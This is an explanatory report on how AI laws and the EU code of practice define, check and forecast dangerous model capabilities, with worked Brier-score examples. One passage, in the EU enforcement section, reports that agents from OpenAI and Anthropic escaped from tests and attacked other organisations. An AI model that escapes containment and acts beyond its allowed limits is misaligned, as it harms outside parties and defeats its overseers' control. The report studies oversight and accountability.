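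Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the law required very little of a company, which need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", keep to it and be honest about it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) had already analysed which actions OpenAI's policy requires and which it only allows or encourages, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They concluded that the policy guaranteed no risk mitigation practices. Such a framework is hard to violate. GPT-5.3-Codex became a legal problem because of one of the framework's few lines that began with "Require".

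A commenter in an online discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the ban on false statements would encourage companies to stop talking about catastrophic risk altogether. Large developers cannot stay entirely silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can keep those summaries brief and say nothing more in interviews or blog posts.

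The law places some limits on vagueness. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a compliant framework, so a developer whose framework described no thresholds would risk a fine. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body defined a cyber threshold precisely, as engineers did with Level 4 for self-driving cars, a developer that adopted it would be bound by a definition it had not written. Legislators called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, but the law leaves it to others to set the standards.

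Revisions to developers' frameworks since January 2026 offer only weak evidence that developers have become vaguer. The change OpenAI promised in February would make its framework more precise, but would also require safeguards for fewer models. In September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the 2025 thresholds. Anthropic similarly made its threshold for automated AI research more exact but reduced the consequences of meeting it. Both companies moved towards promising less, which protects a developer from the law at least as well as vagueness does.

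Neither case shows that the law was the cause. Anthropic attributed its changes mainly to competition. It had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can therefore keep ambitious goals in one document and legally binding commitments in another. But the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both, so Anthropic could still be liable if it lied about following the voluntary policy.

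### New York and Washington

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow much the same model, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish a framework and a transparency report, and send the state confidential risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*).

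The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball calls it a "self-regulatory safety framework" in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to deadlines for implementing it.

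| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who defines dangerous capabilities | Each developer | Each developer | Not settled; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Attorney general, after the event | State officials receive regular summaries | Outside auditors, whom the companies must hire by 31 December 2026 |
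| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None reported |

New York's law adds little to the definition of developers' claims, because developers still write their own frameworks. It mainly helps with verification. Officials will hear about incidents sooner, and when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. A permanent office can build the expertise to question a threshold before anything goes wrong, which California's attorney general has less opportunity to do.

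The accord could contribute most to verification, since neither state requires developers to hire an outside auditor. But the companies must have auditors in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so for the first few weeks the auditors may have no common standard to audit against. If each auditor used its client's own framework, it would face the same problem as the Midas Project, where the developer that wrote the disputed sentence also claims to know what it means. The accord's name does not identify a level of capability, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

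A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company claims to have kept it. Missing one of the accord's deadlines does not itself break the law, but a company that then falsely announces that an auditor has approved its controls against catastrophic risk may have broken California's law.

Federal law could override both states' laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that Congress or a federal agency acting within its powers has displaced the state's rules. According to the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state AI regulation, and 36 state attorneys general then opposed another in a defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into preempting state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice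 Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Neither an executive order nor an accord that companies join voluntarily can repeal a state law by itself. California was still enforcing its laws against an AI developer in November 2026.

SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with its own. This option does not cover the safety frameworks or the ban on false statements, so a developer that used it would still be answerable in California for what it said about its thresholds.

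### Two audiences

A developer now describes the same models to regulators, customers and investors. Investors pay for powerful systems, while regulators want to know that those systems are under control. If the developer gives two audiences different accounts, it may be liable under an AI law for one and under securities or consumer law for the other. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Cooley, call this "dual misrepresentation risk".

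Suppose a listed developer tells California in its confidential quarterly summary that it cannot rule out that an internal model could carry out a major cyberattack alone. The same week, its chief executive tells investors that "all our models are well below dangerous levels". If the share price falls when the truth comes out, investors can use the summary as evidence that the company knew its statement was misleading. The attorney general can also sue over the chief executive's remark, because the ban in SB 53 covers statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. If investors held a billion shares and lost $5 on each, their claims could reach $5 billion, 5,000 times California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation.

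Investors would first have to find out about the summary. SB 53 exempts these documents from the state's public records law, so the contradiction might stay hidden until a lawsuit or a whistleblower exposed it.

Something similar happened with Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Cruise also had to report the accident to regulators, and the public learned the full story after California suspended Cruise's permit. The judge in the investors' lawsuit compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found that they differed enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that the company knew it.

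Two statements can also appear to conflict because they use similar words for different things. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex could "take on long-running tasks" but, later in the same document, reported no evidence of long-range autonomy. Both statements may be true, since working on code for hours is much easier than completing a cyberattack unaided. But a customer, an investor and a judge could each understand them differently, and OpenAI had no test that distinguished the two abilities.

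Pao and colleagues recommend that companies use each term in the same sense everywhere and record the evidence for a claim before making it. Both habits would make capability claims easier to check. Pao and colleagues also advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "fully", which can make a general message testable. They suggest that "plain, nontechnical language" is safer in public because courts are less likely to judge it against a definition.

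## The EU code of practice: capability tiers and dated forecasts

California lets each developer decide how precisely to word its capability thresholds. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use measurable thresholds and to estimate when their models will pass the next one.

### How the code gets its force

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu,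 the people who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out the duties. Until a formal European standard exists, it lets companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for this purpose.

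Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but must find another way to show that it meets them. The Commission said it would focus its enforcement for companies that sign on whether they keep to the code.

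During the first year, the Commission relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred method. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the formal powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the limit would be $1.8 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company even if the violation was only negligent, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer to a request for information.

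The Commission can also insist on better access than outside evaluators usually get. METR, for example, saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request every level of access that a developer's employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

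The first test of these powers concerns containment more than capability. By mid-October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. Stanciuc wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

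Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The answer also matters for capability claims, because a developer's strongest model is often unreleased.

### Tiers that someone can measure

The code requires every signatory to define tiers, or levels of danger, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

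Several developers would have trouble meeting these conditions with their existing thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold as harm at "severe scale" without specifying a measurement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber tiers, so Anthropic would have to define them elsewhere. Astra has already met OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, so OpenAI would need to add another.

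A developer must also justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable, and apply a safety margin that allows for weak testing and later improvements to the model. A developer that reported a result like Claude Opus 4.5's 1.97×, just under a warning signal of 2×, would have to explain why a margin of 0.03 was enough.

However, the code does not define "measurable", and it lets developers estimate risk in words such as "moderate". Developers also choose how much risk they accept, but they must set their tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement critical because it prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. A developer can still revise its framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving the revision.

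### The report to the AI Office

A developer must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The list is unusually helpful because the developer has to state in advance what would prove its justification wrong.

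The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. A developer that ran a test several times could not report only the lowest score. The developer must also attach at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks. The samples must be chosen at random so that the developer cannot pick the ones that look best.

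A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a serious incident, new tools for the model, better testing methods or another development has materially undermined the report's justification. If another team got much better performance from a model than its developer had, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo, the developer would probably have to revise its rule-out. The developer must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on every risk.

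Unlike California's law, the code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. They must have no financial dependence on the developer. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous.
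- The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer could try to exploit the first exception by releasing a series of slightly better models and comparing each with the one before. The code does not clearly rule this out. If each model scored 2% higher than its predecessor, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). Comparing every model with the last one that outsiders had tested would prevent this.

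### A date for the next tier

The code also contains the clearest official demand for a dated capability forecast. For each risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. If its best model is at the second of four cyber tiers, it must estimate when it will have one at the third.

The duty covers any model the developer expects to "have", including models it doesn't plan to release. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties and log every change to its framework, so it cannot replace a forecast that is proving wrong without leaving a record. An honest mistake should carry little legal risk, because the code treats information about future developments as "subject to change". American law similarly shields many forecasts from investors' lawsuits.

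Developers may give either a probability distribution or just a range of dates, and a range is much harder to check. Suppose a developer predicts that it will reach the next tier "between 2027 and 2030" and does so in 2031. The miss is unremarkable if the developer meant that it was 60% sure, but serious if it meant 99%.

It is unclear whether any developer has published its estimates. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework with a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers, which a willing company could use as a template. The code requires developers to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may also remove sensitive commercial information, and the expected date of a major advance would be an obvious example.

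### Scoring a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast that gives a probability and a date, once the date has passed. A common method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

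Suppose a developer gives a 70% chance that it will have a model at the next tier by the end of 2027. If it has no such model by then, its score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If it does have one, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Claiming 90% to sound confident would raise the expected score to 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81).

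A single score of 0.49 proves little, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. One developer's 70% forecasts might come true 70% of the time, while an overconfident developer's come true only 40% of the time. One failed forecast couldn't show which developer had made it, but over 20 independent forecasts the first would average 14 successes and the second 8. If an observer called any developer with 10 or fewer successes overconfident, they would wrongly accuse the first about 5% of the time and miss the second about 13% of the time.

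A probability distribution over dates can produce several scores. In this example, the developer reaches the tier in September 2027.

| Reached by | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| June 2027 | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| End of 2027 | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.11 | | 0.33 |

A did better than B, but all three rows depend on the same event, so they are much weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be. The AI Office could build a longer record across companies. If ten developers each gave probabilities for the four named risks, it would have 40 forecasts after one round. These would not be fully independent either, since one new training method could bring many of the dates forward at once.

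Developers also have some control over the events they forecast, unlike meteorologists. A developer that gave a 20% chance of reaching a tier by December could improve its score by postponing a test until January. The code doesn't reward accurate forecasts or penalize inaccurate ones, so developers currently have little reason either to postpone tests for a better score or to forecast carefully.

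### OpenAI's research intern

One prominent public forecast came due in September 2026, but the goal as reported had no test, pass mark or verifier. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by that month and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result.

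Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It would rise even if an agent spent three days on a task and failed.

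OpenAI's data on success is more relevant. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This suggests that the "intern" needed a fair amount of supervision on tasks much shorter than a few days. That does not contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and OpenAI did not specify how much supervision would be too much.

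The claim is probably true by OpenAI's definition. In November, METR estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. This supports the claim, although METR's tasks had checkable answers and a researcher's tasks often do not. But OpenAI did not define the goal well enough to settle whether it was met. It gave no success rate for "can carry out", so it could have announced success whether its agents completed 20% of the longer tasks or 80%, and it is hard to think of a result that would have forced it to report failure.

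The forecast also can't get a Brier score, because Altman gave no probability. If he had said 70% and an independent judge had agreed that OpenAI met the goal, he would have scored 0.09. OpenAI could have made the goal checkable by committing in 2025 to have an outside evaluator set 50 research tasks that had each taken a skilled researcher two to four days. The system would have had to complete at least 30 of the tasks by 30 September 2026, with no more than one human intervention in each.

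OpenAI still has time to do this for its next deadline, March 2028. Its description of that goal is already open to dispute. Bellan described a "fully automated" researcher, while OpenAI now describes one that can "work under human supervision". A system could fit both descriptions, but one that needed frequent help would fit only the second.

### What only the regulator sees

The AI Office could examine a claim like this more thoroughly than the public can. Developers can share failed tests, plans for future models and unflattering forecasts with the Office without helping competitors or attackers, because the Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential. They have reason to be more guarded in public reports. Anthropic, for example, was more open in its private risk report than in its public one about how close it might be to its threshold.

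But the public then has to trust the AI Office to notice a weak argument and act on it, and the office may not have enough people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. METR needed eleven weeks to investigate one question at one company. It also published its reasoning where it could, so that outsiders like Cotra could challenge Anthropic's verdict. Nobody outside the Commission can challenge a confidential Model Report in this way.

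The code also gives outsiders evidence from independent evaluators. After release, developers must give these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers generally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic could redact METR's findings indefinitely. The evaluators can check what a released model does, but they cannot see the developer's forecasts or internal models.

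Forecasts become less sensitive with time. A developer might reasonably hide that it expects to reach a dangerous cyber tier in June 2027, but by 2028 the prediction would reveal much less about its plans. Developers could agree to let the AI Office publish each forecast a year after its date, along with the outcome and the Brier score. Outsiders would learn which companies' predictions to trust, and developers would make each forecast knowing that the public would eventually see it.
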